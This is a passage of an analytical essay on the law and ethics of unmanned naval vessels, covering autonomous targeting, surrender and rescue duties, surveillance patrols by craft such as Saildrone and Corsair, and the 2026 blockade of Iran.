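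A neutral warship may arrive where an autonomous weapon is operating, and its class may not reveal its nationality. Sparrow and Lucas therefore think the weapon may also need information about where the ship has been and how it is behaving. The weapon's designers could let it attack only ships that are firing, but then it could not begin an attack, which is mostly what a navy wants it to do. A commander can also announce a danger zone, which will keep many neutral ships away, but a neutral ship that enters does not become a lawful target just by being there.

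Surrender is harder for a machine to detect. A crew may lower its flag, stop the engines, turn its guns away or signal with lights, and an attacker has to interpret these signs together. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a radio beacon that tells autonomous weapons they have surrendered. This could work for a ship with a working transmitter, but a badly damaged ship may be unable to signal at all, even though it no longer threatens anyone. An enemy might also use the beacon to protect a ship that is still fighting.

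Missiles already hit ships that have surrendered or lost the ability to fight since the launch. If a submarine fires a torpedo and its target then surrenders, Sparrow and Lucas regard the sinking as a tragedy but not a crime. If a ship fires on a vessel that has clearly surrendered, the attack is a war crime. An autonomous boat could be classed as either a weapon or a vessel. If it is a weapon, the officer who sends it only needs to have acted properly at the time, but if it is a vessel, it apparently has to recognize surrender before it attacks.

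They do not choose between the two descriptions, but note that legal opinion was moving toward treating the larger autonomous craft as vessels. They also think the weapon description becomes less convincing when days pass between launch and attack. That seems right, and the length of the delay is probably a better guide than the navy's label. An explosive boat that takes three hours to reach a moored frigate is much like a slow torpedo, but the comparison doesn't fit a boat that roams for a week.

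Sparrow and Lucas then argue that a common reason for using unmanned vessels, that they have no crew to endanger, also counts against full autonomy. The law requires precautions that are feasible, and feasibility depends partly on the danger to the people taking them. An unmanned vessel might therefore have to go closer to the target, switch on a sensor that reveals its position, or wait for a supervisor's permission. In its strongest form, the argument would make fully autonomous attacks unethical.

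They reply that the vessel has military value, so a precaution that would probably destroy it may not be feasible, and that friendly forces may depend on it for their own safety. Both replies have some force for a ship carrying 16 missiles ahead of a fleet, but they are weaker for an explosive boat, which the navy intends to lose anyway. The navy does have a reason to keep the boat hidden, since a warship that detects it may escape or shoot it, but hiding it helps the attack succeed more than it protects anyone.

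Contacting a supervisor again exposes the weapon to detection and jamming. A weapon that contacts one only when a target is uncertain must also recognize which targets are uncertain, and that may be no easier than identifying them.

Sparrow and Lucas disagree about whether software could ever judge proportionality. Sparrow thinks this requires an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future, while Lucas believes machines might eventually do better than people. They agree that the open sea makes the task easier, because fewer civilians are nearby. But an attack on a loaded tanker could ruin a coast's fisheries, and the attacking commander would have to predict where the oil would drift and decide how much the damage matters.

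Even a very accurate weapon could keep neutral shipping away. Sparrow and Lucas argue that if merchant crews refuse to sail through waters where autonomous weapons are operating, freedom of navigation suffers, however small the actual risk. They note that states eventually accepted submarines, which once raised similar fears, and expect them to accept armed robotic vessels too.

Sparrow also argues that autonomous weapons disrespect enemy combatants in a way that ordinary weapons do not. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, calls this distinction illusory. The long use of mines and torpedoes supports the reply and also counts against the dignity argument. But the reply does not address surrender or neutral ships, where the difficulty is what the weapon can detect and how long it acts without a person checking.

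### Survivors in the water

People who abandon a sinking ship may be hundreds of miles from land and can die of cold within hours. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 therefore requires the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. This includes enemy sailors, who are no longer fighting once they are in the water. The duty does not require a crew to stop during a battle or accept serious danger to its own ship.

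An unmanned vessel can approach survivors without risking a crew, so Sparrow and Lucas think its duty to help might be stronger than a crewed ship's. But a vessel without rescue equipment can do little, and a navy could avoid the duty by not installing any. It is more reasonable to expect a rescue from a large vessel that fires missiles and then sails on than from a cruise missile.

Sparrow and Lucas doubted in 2016 that unmanned vessels could take prisoners aboard, and suggested inflatable life rafts and emergency beacons instead. *Naval robots and rescue*, a later article by Sparrow and others, argues that states should demand some rescue capacity in unmanned systems meant for war at sea. Defense.info's *The Coming of Unmanned Vessels to Maritime Warfare* accepts that unmanned vessels could help people find survivors, but asks whether the duty towards survivors requires more.

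The Corsair's rescue of two American helicopter pilots in June 2026 has since weakened the technical objection. The pilots were on the same side as the boat's operators and presumably wanted to climb aboard. Frightened enemy sailors might not want to, some might be too badly hurt to try, and a 24-foot boat could not hold the crew of a frigate. The boat could still drop a raft and report the survivors' position.

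The convention places the duty on the warring parties, and equipment on the attacking vessel is only one way to meet it. A navy can also send a crewed ship or an aircraft, or broadcast the position so that neutral ships can help, as a civilian ship helped the crew of the Russian Su-30. A navy that attacks with explosive boats alone has to arrange the rescue before they leave, because none of the boats will be there afterwards.

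## Intelligence collection

Software can run most of a patrol when the vessel only watches, listens and reports. Such a vessel cannot fire at the wrong ship, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to it. Jonathan Panter, a former naval officer, wrote for the Center for Maritime Strategy that sensing is among the least controversial uses of unmanned vessels because it avoids the ethical and legal problems of weapons. That reasoning no longer applies once someone uses the vessel's reports to aim a weapon.

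### A month-long patrol

Suppose a navy suspects that tankers are meeting at night off a coast to transfer oil, and sends a small craft with cameras, radar and a radio receiver to watch for 30 days. An intelligence officer picks a square of sea 20 nautical miles on each side and describes what interests her, such as two large ships lying within 200 metres of each other for more than an hour. The craft sails there by itself, keeps clear of traffic and records what it detects.

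An unmanned vessel cannot send home everything it records. A camera that produces 4 million bits a second fills about 43 gigabytes a day, and a link that carries 64,000 bits a second would need two months to send one day's video. The software therefore has to filter what it sends. It might log 400 contacts a day as lines of text and send pictures only of the 20 that best fit the description an officer gave it. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each picture needs a little over three hours for the 20, but would need 67 hours for all 400.

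The analyst then works out what the pictures mean. Two tankers side by side may be transferring oil, or one may be helping the other with a broken engine. She can compare them with port records, ask for more pictures, or wait for the next night.

| Step | Who or what does it | What a mistake usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area and what counts as unusual | An officer, before departure | A wasted patrol |
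| Sailing and recording | The vessel | A gap in the record |
| Filtering | Software aboard | A ship that nobody looks at |
| Raising an alert | Software aboard | Ten minutes of an analyst's time |
| Judging what it means | An analyst, perhaps days later | A false entry in a database |

If the software labels a fishing boat as a tanker, an analyst can correct the label, and the error does not harm the crew as a mistaken shot could.

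Missed ships are harder to notice than false alerts, because nobody looks at the 380 contacts a day that the software doesn't flag. A navy can check for them by having the craft send pictures of ten of these contacts each day, chosen at random. If an analyst sees 300 over 30 days and none deserved an alert, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of all unflagged contacts did. That could still mean nearly four missed ships a day, so the check would catch only a badly faulty filter.

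If the analyst starts work only when the craft comes home, the patrol is fully delegated.

### Task Force 59

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring unmanned craft and artificial intelligence into its Middle East operations. One of its first craft was the wind- and solar-powered Saildrone. A Saildrone spent more than 30 days at sea in the Gulf of Aqaba before the task force began trials in the Persian Gulf in January 2022, according to NAVCENT (2022), the Navy's command for the region. Later that year, the regional commander said two vessels had each operated for more than 100 consecutive days, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding command.

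Use of unmanned vessels then grew quickly. The Navy had 20 unmanned surface vessels in or near the Gulf at the end of 2022, and it and its allies wanted 100 between the Red Sea and the Gulf a year later, according to Galdorisi, in *The Broadening Global Effort to Accelerate Unmanned Maritime Systems Development*. DefenseScoop's *Navy's Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* (2023) puts the total operating time of such vessels at more than 30,000 hours by January 2023. By that October, Task Force 59 had run about 15 types of drone for 55,000 hours and taken part in six operational deployments, according to Nextgov's *Navy's 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI* (2023).

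Spread over 25 months, 55,000 hours is equivalent to about three craft working around the clock. Three craft could watch only a tiny part of the fleet's area, which runs some 5,000 miles from Suez around Arabia to Kuwait, according to Saildrone's *Integrating USVs & AI into an Operational Maritime Environment*.

It is harder to establish what the craft found. Saildrone, which has a commercial interest in the technology, describes a network that detected abnormal behaviour at sea and alerted crewed ships. In a 2022 exercise, unmanned vessels identified practice targets and reported them to command centres ashore, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Unmanned vessels integrated for ops tracking Iranian ships* (2023) describes a move from experiments to real operations. But the published totals cover hours and exercises,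 and a craft can spend 100 days at sea without seeing anything useful. Counts of smugglers found, ships missed and false alerts would be much better evidence of whether the patrols worked.

The task force began using Corsairs in the region in late March 2026. The Navy also took Corsairs to an exercise off Panama that ended in August, where they impressed Panamanian security leaders, according to *Corsair Autonomous Surface Craft Help Patrol Panamanian Waters* (Seapower Magazine, 2026). That account comes from the Pentagon's own news service.

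Contractors own and operate many of the task force's drones, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). The person supervising a patrol may therefore be a company employee, which is reasonable for taking pictures but more doubtful for choosing targets.

### The rescue off Oman

At around 3 a.m. local time on 9 June 2026, an American Apache helicopter went down near the coast of Oman. A Corsair drone boat reached the two crew members and carried them to another spot at sea, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. CENTCOM said the rescue took about two hours. A CENTCOM spokesman said the military chose the boat because it was nearby and capable, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026).

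Military officials told American media that an operator had remotely piloted the drone boat that rescued the downed Apache crew, according to *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* (Beattie, 2026). This is the clearest account of who controlled the boat, although a US official's statement that it "located" the crew, who were then able to board it, could suggest that it acted alone (ABC7 Los Angeles, *What to know about the unmanned drone boat*, 2026). TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* adds that Corsairs normally keep human operators in the loop by datalink, and that the boat's ability to spot and track objects automatically would have helped with the search.

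The rescue is a poor example of a machine acting alone because people chose the boat and gave it a new task, and a person apparently steered it for at least part of the trip. Software may have found the men in the dark or kept the boat on course, but neither account distinguishes the software's work from the operator's.

The incident does show what a human can add to a patrol. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Beattie that the boat's role was surprising because such craft do surveillance and are not necessarily equipped for rescue. A craft that followed only its original orders might have recorded two men in the water and continued.

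### Searching an ocean and watching a strait

In *The Navy’s New Unmanned Fleet Need a Captain on Deck* (The National Interest, 2023), Panter argues that surveillance by small craft is useful but narrow. They cannot cover a wide area as often as satellites in low orbit can, and aircraft see much farther. He also notes the irony that a craft beyond the horizon needs satellites to send its pictures home.

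The horizon formula given earlier supports him. A radar on a 4-metre mast can detect a 25-metre-high ship from 29 kilometres away, so one craft can cover a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres. The Persian Gulf covers roughly 250,000 square kilometres, so a navy would need nearly 100 craft to watch it for large ships and more than 500 to watch it for speedboats. The actual numbers would be higher, because the circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps.

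A strait is much easier to monitor than open sea. The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so one craft in the middle could detect every large ship that passed, and two could detect speedboats across the full width. A speedboat at 30 knots could travel 60 nautical miles between pictures from a satellite that returned every two hours.

Panter concedes that small craft can stay out longer than aircraft. Saronic projected from a multi-day test in January 2026 that a Corsair could loiter for more than 50 days. In that test, eight boats covered a total of more than 4,500 nautical miles, at times without communications, according to gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue*. These results are the company's own.

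Small craft can also get within a few hundred metres of a tanker. At that distance, a camera can show the name on the hull and whether a hose connects the tanker to its neighbour, details that satellite radar images usually don't show.

The dependence on satellites is harder to answer. Task Force 59 has launched a drone from a US Coast Guard cutter to help relay pictures when communications are blocked, according to a Navy release on DVIDS, the US military's media service. This works only if a cutter is nearby, and the Navy uses unmanned craft partly because it has too few crewed ships. Panter is probably right about the open Pacific, but his objection is much weaker in a strait or outside a harbour. In wider waters, a navy can use satellites and aircraft to find a ship and send a small craft to inspect it.

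### Disputed waters and radio silence

Software can easily keep a vessel on one side of a line on a chart, but deciding where to draw that line is a political matter. Under the law of the sea, foreign ships may pass through a country's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, but they lose that right if they collect information to the prejudice of its defence or security. An unmanned vessel could therefore break the rules just by recording data as it passes through. Farther out, in the zone of up to 200 nautical miles where a coastal state controls fishing and drilling, China claims the right to forbid foreign military surveys, but the United States rejects that claim.

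In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines, even though an American survey ship, USNS Bowditch, was close by and about to recover it. The drone was measuring the temperature and saltiness of the water, which affect how sound travels, and navies use these measurements to hunt submarines. The survey ship's crew asked for the drone back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. China returned it five days later.

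Because an unmanned craft puts no sailors at risk, a government may send it closer to a rival's coast than it would send a crewed ship. Panter's *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* compares this to an insured person taking more risks, and warns that the rival may think an attack is coming. An officer who understands the diplomatic situation should therefore decide how close the craft may go, and review that limit if a crisis begins while the craft is at sea.

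She also has to decide when the craft may risk a transmission. A picture of a new pier will be nearly as useful next week, but a smuggler 40 nautical miles from harbour at 10 knots will arrive in four hours, so a report sent tomorrow would be too late to catch him. She might allow the craft to transmit when it sees a warship leaving port or people in the water, and make it store everything else. The software can apply such a rule by itself, but it cannot refer a doubtful case to her without transmitting. An enemy who guesses the rule could also send out a decoy to make the craft reveal itself.

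### When someone tries to take the vessel

In late August 2022 the Iranian support ship Shahid Baziar began towing away a Saildrone in the Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the Saildrone, according to Military Times' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026). Several days later the frigate Jamaran pulled two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A Saildrone has no crew to cut a tow line, so in both cases people elsewhere had to get the craft back.

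The war in 2026 made such incidents more dangerous. In September, Iran captured a Dive-LD, a 19-foot American underwater drone that had broken down while surveying the area. A Dive-LD costs about $2.5 million, according to Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The Pentagon said the captured drone was an older model and carried no classified sonar or radar. Clark thought that Iranian engineers could copy its mechanical parts but that its software had built-in defences. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit a Saildrone at the entrance to the strait, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026).

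About a week after the capture, US forces destroyed two small boats that CENTCOM said had tried to take a Saildrone. Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats off the southern coast and said several fishermen were missing, according to AP's *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*. The reports apparently describe the same event, and both could be accurate, since a fishing crew can try to tow away a drone.

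An unarmed patrol had therefore led to the use of force, and perhaps to deaths. The US military has long said that the Saildrone's technology is commercially available and not sensitive. If so, keeping one craft out of Iranian hands was a weak reason to risk killing fishermen, although the United States may also have wanted to discourage further seizures. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization, told Military Times that the military has not settled how to tell when a drone has been useful enough to justify its loss, and someone has to make that judgment before deciding whether to defend it.

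The vessel can safely handle some of the response to a capture attempt by itself. If it detects a tow line, it can sound an alarm, send its position and erase its recordings, which might otherwise reveal to an enemy what ships the navy was watching. Erasing them also destroys any data the vessel has not yet sent, so an officer should decide beforehand whether losing that data would be worse than letting an enemy obtain it.

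### From a track to a target

Collection becomes part of targeting when someone uses it to choose what to attack or to aim a weapon. The vessel may need no new equipment. For example, a scout might report a ship's position every six hours. At 20 knots, the ship can move 120 nautical miles between reports, so the reports are useful for studying its usual movements but not for aiming a missile. If an officer changes the interval to one minute, the ship can move only a third of a nautical mile between reports, which may be enough information for a missile ship within range to fire on it.

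The filter should change as well, because analysts can tolerate more false alarms than missile crews can. If ten of 1,000 vessels are smugglers, a loose setting might flag nine smugglers and 100 harmless boats, while a strict setting might flag five smugglers and two harmless boats. An analyst would probably accept the loose setting, since she wants to miss as few smugglers as possible and can discard the false alarms. A navy that fed the same alerts to a weapon would be relying on a filter its staff had deliberately set to allow false alarms.

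Suppose an unmanned scout vessel finds an enemy supply ship and sends the track to an officer on a destroyer, who approves a missile attack. By then, the scout's software had already chosen which ship to report and how to classify it. It may also have left out a passenger ferry half a mile away because nobody had told it to report ferries. If so, the officer could not weigh the danger to the ferry. Delegating collection therefore limits what she can consider, even though she makes the final decision to attack.

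An intelligence error that does no harm at first can also kill people later. An analyst may enter a building or a ship in a database after a patrol, and planners may use the entry years later to select a target, as they did with the outdated record of the school at Minab.

A navy can reduce this risk by treating the handover of a track to a missile ship as a separate decision. A person should first look at the original picture and check how old it is and what else is nearby, because the analyst who first saw it may have been answering a different question. This check will not always be possible in a fast battle, but a scout that can send a track every minute can probably also send a picture.

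The US Navy's plans may make the handover harder to see. Its *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026 assign medium unmanned vessels to "scouting, screening, and striking", Military Times reports. They introduce "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which will define what a crewed or unmanned unit may do independently. Admiral Caudle said the levels will depend partly on how well a unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and deliver effects without waiting for headquarters. Because a vessel may be very good at finding ships but unfit to choose which one to sink, the Navy would do well to set separate levels for reporting and for firing.

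A vessel that both scouts and fires does not have to send the target's track to another ship, so there may be no receiving officer to check it again. The Navy then has to decide where in the process an officer should make that check.

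## Blockade

A navy that blockades an enemy's coast wants merchant ships to turn back undamaged, so its crews spend far more time questioning ships than firing at them. They have hours to question a tanker sailing at 12 knots, so they rarely face the time pressure that can justify automatic fire in missile defence. But unmanned vessels are poorly equipped for some blockade tasks, such as checking a ship's papers and taking control of it.

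### What makes a blockade lawful

A state may blockade only an enemy, and only during an armed conflict. No modern treaty lists all the conditions for a lawful blockade, so lawyers mostly use two expert manuals, neither of which is binding. International lawyers and naval experts adopted the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* in 1994, and it was published in 1995. The US Naval War College publishes *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition*, which is intended to restate only existing law.

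Under the San Remo Manual, a state that imposes a blockade must declare it and notify all belligerent and neutral states. The declaration must specify the blockade's start, duration, location and extent, and how long neutral ships have to leave. The blockade must be effective, apply impartially to ships of every flag and allow access to neutral ports.

The American blockade of Iran shows how much the wording of a declaration matters. On 12 April 2026 President Trump announced a blockade of all ships entering or leaving the Strait of Hormuz. This would have cut off ports in six neutral states, including Kuwait and Iraq. Within a day CENTCOM announced a narrower blockade, which covered only ships going to or from Iranian ports and gave neutral ships 24 hours to leave them. *A Blockade by the Book* (Rogiers, 2026) argues that the operation would have been unlawful without this change. An unmanned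 vessel that followed the president's version would have turned back ships bound for Kuwait. *Why the U.S. "Blockade" of Iran Lacks Legal Foundation*, published by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, calls even the narrower blockade legally flawed and questions its feasibility.

A blockade can be effective even if some ships get through. According to Rogiers, the Newport Manual requires a "sufficient degree of probability of capture". That probability is roughly the chance of detecting a ship multiplied by the chance of stopping it once detected. Unmanned vessels can raise the chance of detection cheaply. The Gulf of Oman is about 340 kilometres across at its widest, and a vessel with a 4-metre mast can detect a large ship 29 kilometres away on either side, so a line of six could in principle detect every tanker that crossed it.

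Suppose crewed ships alone would detect 60% of blockade runners and could stop half of those, which gives a 30% chance of capture. If unmanned vessels raise detection to 95%, the chance of capture rises to about 48%. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 50%, so any further increase would require more boarding teams.

Software could help keep a blockade impartial by applying the same rule to ships of every flag. The greater danger is probably that people will order exceptions. Huntley (2026), in *The Serious but Not Literal Blockade*, warns that a deal to let Iranian tankers through to China would make the blockade unlawful. A filter that gave low priority to ships with certain owners could have much the same effect and would be harder for outsiders to notice.

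The two manuals disagree about the protection of civilians. The San Remo Manual forbids a blockade if its sole purpose is to starve civilians or if the expected harm to them is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If civilians are short of food, the blockading state must let food through, subject to search. It must also let medical supplies through.

The Newport Manual does not apply the proportionality test to blockades, because it does not consider a blockade an attack and finds no consistent state practice behind the test. The San Remo Manual and the Pentagon's law manual do apply it. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), the second edition also finds no customary duty to let food through. At most, it finds that a state may not arbitrarily refuse a qualified relief organization's request.

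Under either manual, people have to keep making decisions after the blockade begins. Sensors at sea cannot show whether a city's hospitals are running out of insulin, and the hospitals' supplies may change over several months. A government can give its unmanned vessels a list of relief ships to let pass, but it has to review the list itself.

### A tanker with a doubtful destination

Suppose a large, empty tanker is sailing west through the Gulf of Oman at 12 knots. It broadcasts a Panamanian flag and gives its destination as Basra in Iraq, a port the blockade leaves open, but its last three cargoes came from Iran. Its course does not show whether it is bound for Iran, because a westbound ship could call in any Gulf country. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Destroyer Turns Back Two Iran-Linked Tankers* noted this difficulty in the blockade's first days. An unmanned vessel detects the tanker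 29 kilometres away, about 78 minutes before the tanker will reach it.

| Step | Who can do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A machine | A tanker is large and does not hide well from radar |
| Hailing | A machine, then a remote officer | The first call is routine, but the reply may not be |
| Judging the answer | A remote officer | The evidence is mostly in records ashore |
| Diversion | A remote officer | An order by radio is enough if the crew obeys |
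| Visit and search | People aboard | The crew controls what a camera outside can see |
| Capture | People aboard | Someone has to control the ship and look after its crew |
| Force against resistance | A remote officer, with a machine aiming | Someone has to distinguish refusal from inability to stop |

**Detection and hailing.** The vessel's software can track the tanker, photograph the name on its hull and compare its position on radar with the position it broadcasts, which may be false. The software can then play a recorded message announcing the blockade and asking for the ship's flag, owner, last port and destination. Speech software could probably handle a simple reply. A remote officer should take over if the master is confused, argues or reports an emergency.

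A radio call is often enough to make a ship turn back. In the first days of the Iran blockade, six ships turned round after American forces radioed them, according to officials cited by The Maritime Executive. An officer ashore could have made the same calls through an unmanned vessel. But the captains knew that American warships were nearby, and a 24-foot boat alone might have been less persuasive.

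Under the San Remo Manual, a neutral flag is initial evidence that a ship is neutral, but its ownership or charter may show otherwise. For a suspected blockade runner, the flag matters less, and the navy needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that the ship is breaching the blockade. An officer ashore may judge this better than one at sea. If a tanker says it is bound for Basra, for example, she can look up its owner and past voyages and ask the port whether it is expecting the ship.

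Software can gather these records quickly, but it should not decide by itself whether a ship is bound for Iran. If only a few westbound ships are going there, even accurate software will flag many innocent ones. Such errors are tolerable if the navy only asks those ships another question, but much less so if they could lead to a boarding or a missile strike.

One disputed incident resembles this case. In May 2026 an Iranian news agency reported that American forces had turned back a Greek-flagged tanker carrying Iraqi crude to Vietnam (Shafaq News, *US Navy turns back Greek tanker carrying Iraqi crude*, 2026). CENTCOM did not directly confirm the report. If it is accurate, the blockade's own terms should apparently have let the tanker pass, unless the navy had another ground for stopping it. The tanker had crossed the strait with Iran's approval, which may have raised suspicion but does not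 show that it had used an Iranian port.

**Diversion.** The San Remo Manual allows a navy to divert a neutral ship with its consent instead of searching it. If the tanker's master agrees to wait off Oman while the officer checks his story, nobody has to board. An unmanned vessel can follow the tanker for days to check that it stays there, leaving destroyers free for other tasks. If a search at sea is unsafe, the navy may also send the ship to a port to be searched.

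During a visit and search, a boarding team reads the ship's registration, charter and cargo papers, questions the master and looks inside the tanks. For the empty tanker, the decisive evidence may be a message from its owner about where to load. The master could send photographs of his papers, and a small drone could inspect the deck, but the officer would see mainly what the crew chose to show her.

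A search can end in different ways. In May, US Marines searched the Iranian-flagged tanker Celestial Sea, directed its crew to change course, and released it, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Marines Board Iranian Tanker in Gulf of Oman* (2026). JNS's *CENTCOM* reports that American forces boarded the Comoros-flagged tanker Charminar to verify it, then let it continue its voyage.

The San Remo Manual also lets states inspect cargoes in advance and issue certificates. An unmanned vessel could check such a certificate at sea, so people would search the cargo earlier, in port. This would work for a ship loaded with grain, but not for an empty tanker suspected of heading to Iran to load.

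**Capture.** If the search confirms the suspicion, the navy may take the tanker as a prize and hold it until a court decides whether the capture was lawful. Huntley notes that federal district courts hear these cases in the United States. People have to go aboard to control the engine and steering, guard the crew and preserve the papers. A cooperative master might sail to port with only an unmanned vessel following, but he could change his mind on the way.

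A navy may destroy a captured neutral ship only in exceptional cases, and only after making its crew safe. Under the San Remo Manual, the ship's own lifeboats do not count as a safe place unless land is near or another vessel can take the crew aboard. A small unmanned boat has no room for the 25 or so people on a tanker, so a navy could not lawfully use one alone to sink a tanker far from land and other vessels.

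The San Remo Manual permits an attack on a merchant ship that "clearly" resists capture after a warning, subject to the usual limits on harm to civilians. Resistance may be hard to establish. A tanker may keep moving because its master refuses to stop, its steering has failed or nobody has understood the order. A large ship also takes a long time to stop, so for several minutes it may be hard to tell from radar whether its master is obeying.

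In a blockade, there is usually time for a person to decide whether to use force. American forces gave the Gambian-flagged ship Lian Star more than 20 warnings before an aircraft fired a Hellfire missile into its engine room, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Disable Non-Compliant Vessel in Gulf of Oman* (2026). The release does not state whether the aircraft had a pilot aboard. A remote officer could make the same decision with a working link and a clear picture of the situation.

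Where the weapon hits matters as much as who approves the shot. On 6 May a Navy fighter stopped the tanker Hasna by firing 20mm cannon rounds into its rudder, gCaptain reports. On 9 June an aircraft fired into the engine room of the Settebello after its crew repeatedly failed to comply, according to CENTCOM (2026). *US military says it disabled another ship* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to Indian officials, the strike killed three Indian sailors. Software may be able to keep a gun aimed at a rudder more steadily than a gunner can, but neither software nor a remote officer can be sure that an engine room is empty. The officer should therefore order the crew out of it and choose another aim point if she can.

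### Whether an unmanned vessel is a warship

Only some naval vessels may stop merchant ships in wartime. The San Remo Manual gives the right of visit and search to warships and military aircraft. The US Navy's legal handbook allows only warships to exercise belligerent rights at sea, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*. States abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchants, in 1856.

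Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries markings showing its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". It is disputed whether the officer and crew must be aboard.

*The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024) argues that a warship's officers and crew need not be aboard. Cheema and Sarandinaki are Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity. They trace the definition of a warship to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, and argue that its purpose was to put armed ships under state control and military discipline. An officer in California can be as answerable for an unlawful order as one on the bridge. The US Navy's handbook takes the same position, and the Newport Manual's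 second edition accepts that an autonomous vessel's crew may serve ashore or on another ship.

The opposing view starts from the ordinary meaning of "manned". The treaty's drafters had crewed ships in mind, and some commentators would rather create a new legal category than stretch the old one. State practice does not yet settle the matter. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some circumstances, but concluded that this is not enough to establish a definition in customary law. A state could also accept that an uncrewed craft is a ship but deny that it is a warship.

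The use of civilians complicates the American position. Two of the Navy's test vessels, Ranger and Mariner, reportedly each sailed with a civilian master who could press a red button to stop the ship and take manual control. Cheema and Sarandinaki think a civilian captain could make such a vessel an auxiliary, which may support warships but not exercise belligerent rights itself. The same problem could arise ashore, since contractors operate many of Task Force 59's drones. A contractor in Bahrain who ordered a tanker to stop would be neither a commissioned officer nor part of a crew under military discipline.

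If remote command is enough to give an unmanned vessel legal authority to enforce a blockade, the vessel can order a tanker to stop. A master who clearly refuses after a warning then exposes his ship to capture or attack. If remote command is not enough, the master may have no duty to obey, and using force merely because he ignored the order would probably be unlawful. A prize court might also reject the tanker's capture.

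A navy can avoid most of this risk while a warship is nearby. A destroyer's captain can give the order over the unmanned vessel's radio, so that the destroyer exercises the right and the unmanned vessel only relays the order. The Newport Manual already accepts that navies use small craft for visit and search without formally designating them as warships. The dispute therefore matters most for an unmanned vessel patrolling far from any crewed ship.

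The case for remote command is the stronger one when a commissioned officer actually supervises the vessel, because she and her government can then be held responsible for its orders. It is weaker if she supervises ten vessels and receives one picture an hour. It also does not cover the explosive boats used by Russia and Ukraine, which the Newport Manual's second edition classes as weapons, not warships, according to the Lieber Institute. A vessel with all the legal rights of a warship still cannot search a tanker if it carries no boarding party.

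### Tankers off Venezuela and Iran

In December 2025 the US Coast Guard boarded and seized the Skipper, a stateless tanker off Venezuela. Just Security's *Five "Blockades" and One Legal Problem* describes this as peacetime law enforcement, which allows boarding in far fewer circumstances than a wartime blockade does. The law of the sea permits warships and other authorized government ships to board a stateless ship, so a coast guard's unmanned vessel might not need to qualify as a warship. LPE Project's *A Tale of Two Seas* argues that the United States combined sanctions, emergency powers and police powers into something that closely resembled a blockade.

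Armed personnel boarded the Skipper from helicopters, and there is no clear public evidence that unmanned surface vessels helped. Another tanker, the Bella 1, refused to be boarded later that month, and American ships followed it into the North Atlantic before forces seized it in January. A long-range unmanned vessel could have done some of the pursuit, but people would still have had to board the tanker.

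The blockade of Iran was a much larger operation. In April it involved more than 10,000 personnel, 15 warships and over 100 crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Huntley. On 19 April the container ship Touska ignored repeated orders to divert. A destroyer gave verbal warnings, fired warning shots and then fired into the ship's engine room before Marines boarded, Just Security reports. After a similar interception, Rear Admiral Trinque told his audience that such work needs manned platforms.

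The United States lifted the blockade during peace talks in the summer. Seapower's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) gives 14 July as the date it resumed. From then until 27 November, US forces redirected 158 ships and disabled six that refused to comply, according to CENTCOM figures in Republic World's *US Claims to Disable Palau-Flagged Vessel in Gulf of Oman*. About 96% of these 164 ships turned back without disabling fire, but the figures do not show how many of them had to be boarded first.

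They also do not show how many ships got through. Lloyd's List counted at least 26 crossings by shadow-fleet vessels by 20 April, but Rogiers notes that many had apparently crossed only the strait, not the blockade line farther out to sea. In June he judged the blockade effective, partly because reports of successful breaches had stopped.

There is little public evidence of what unmanned surface vessels contributed. Huntley includes them among the forces that may enforce a blockade, which shows that lawyers accept the idea but not that the Navy relied on them. When American forces struck the tanker Kylo, CENTCOM released sea-level footage taken close to its hull. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters* infers that a sea drone filmed it. That is plausible, but it would show only that the drone was used for observation. The Straits Times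 reports that Acting Navy Secretary Cao said unmanned underwater vessels removed mines from the strait. Clearing the mines helped keep the route to neutral ports open, as the law requires, but it did not involve stopping any ships.

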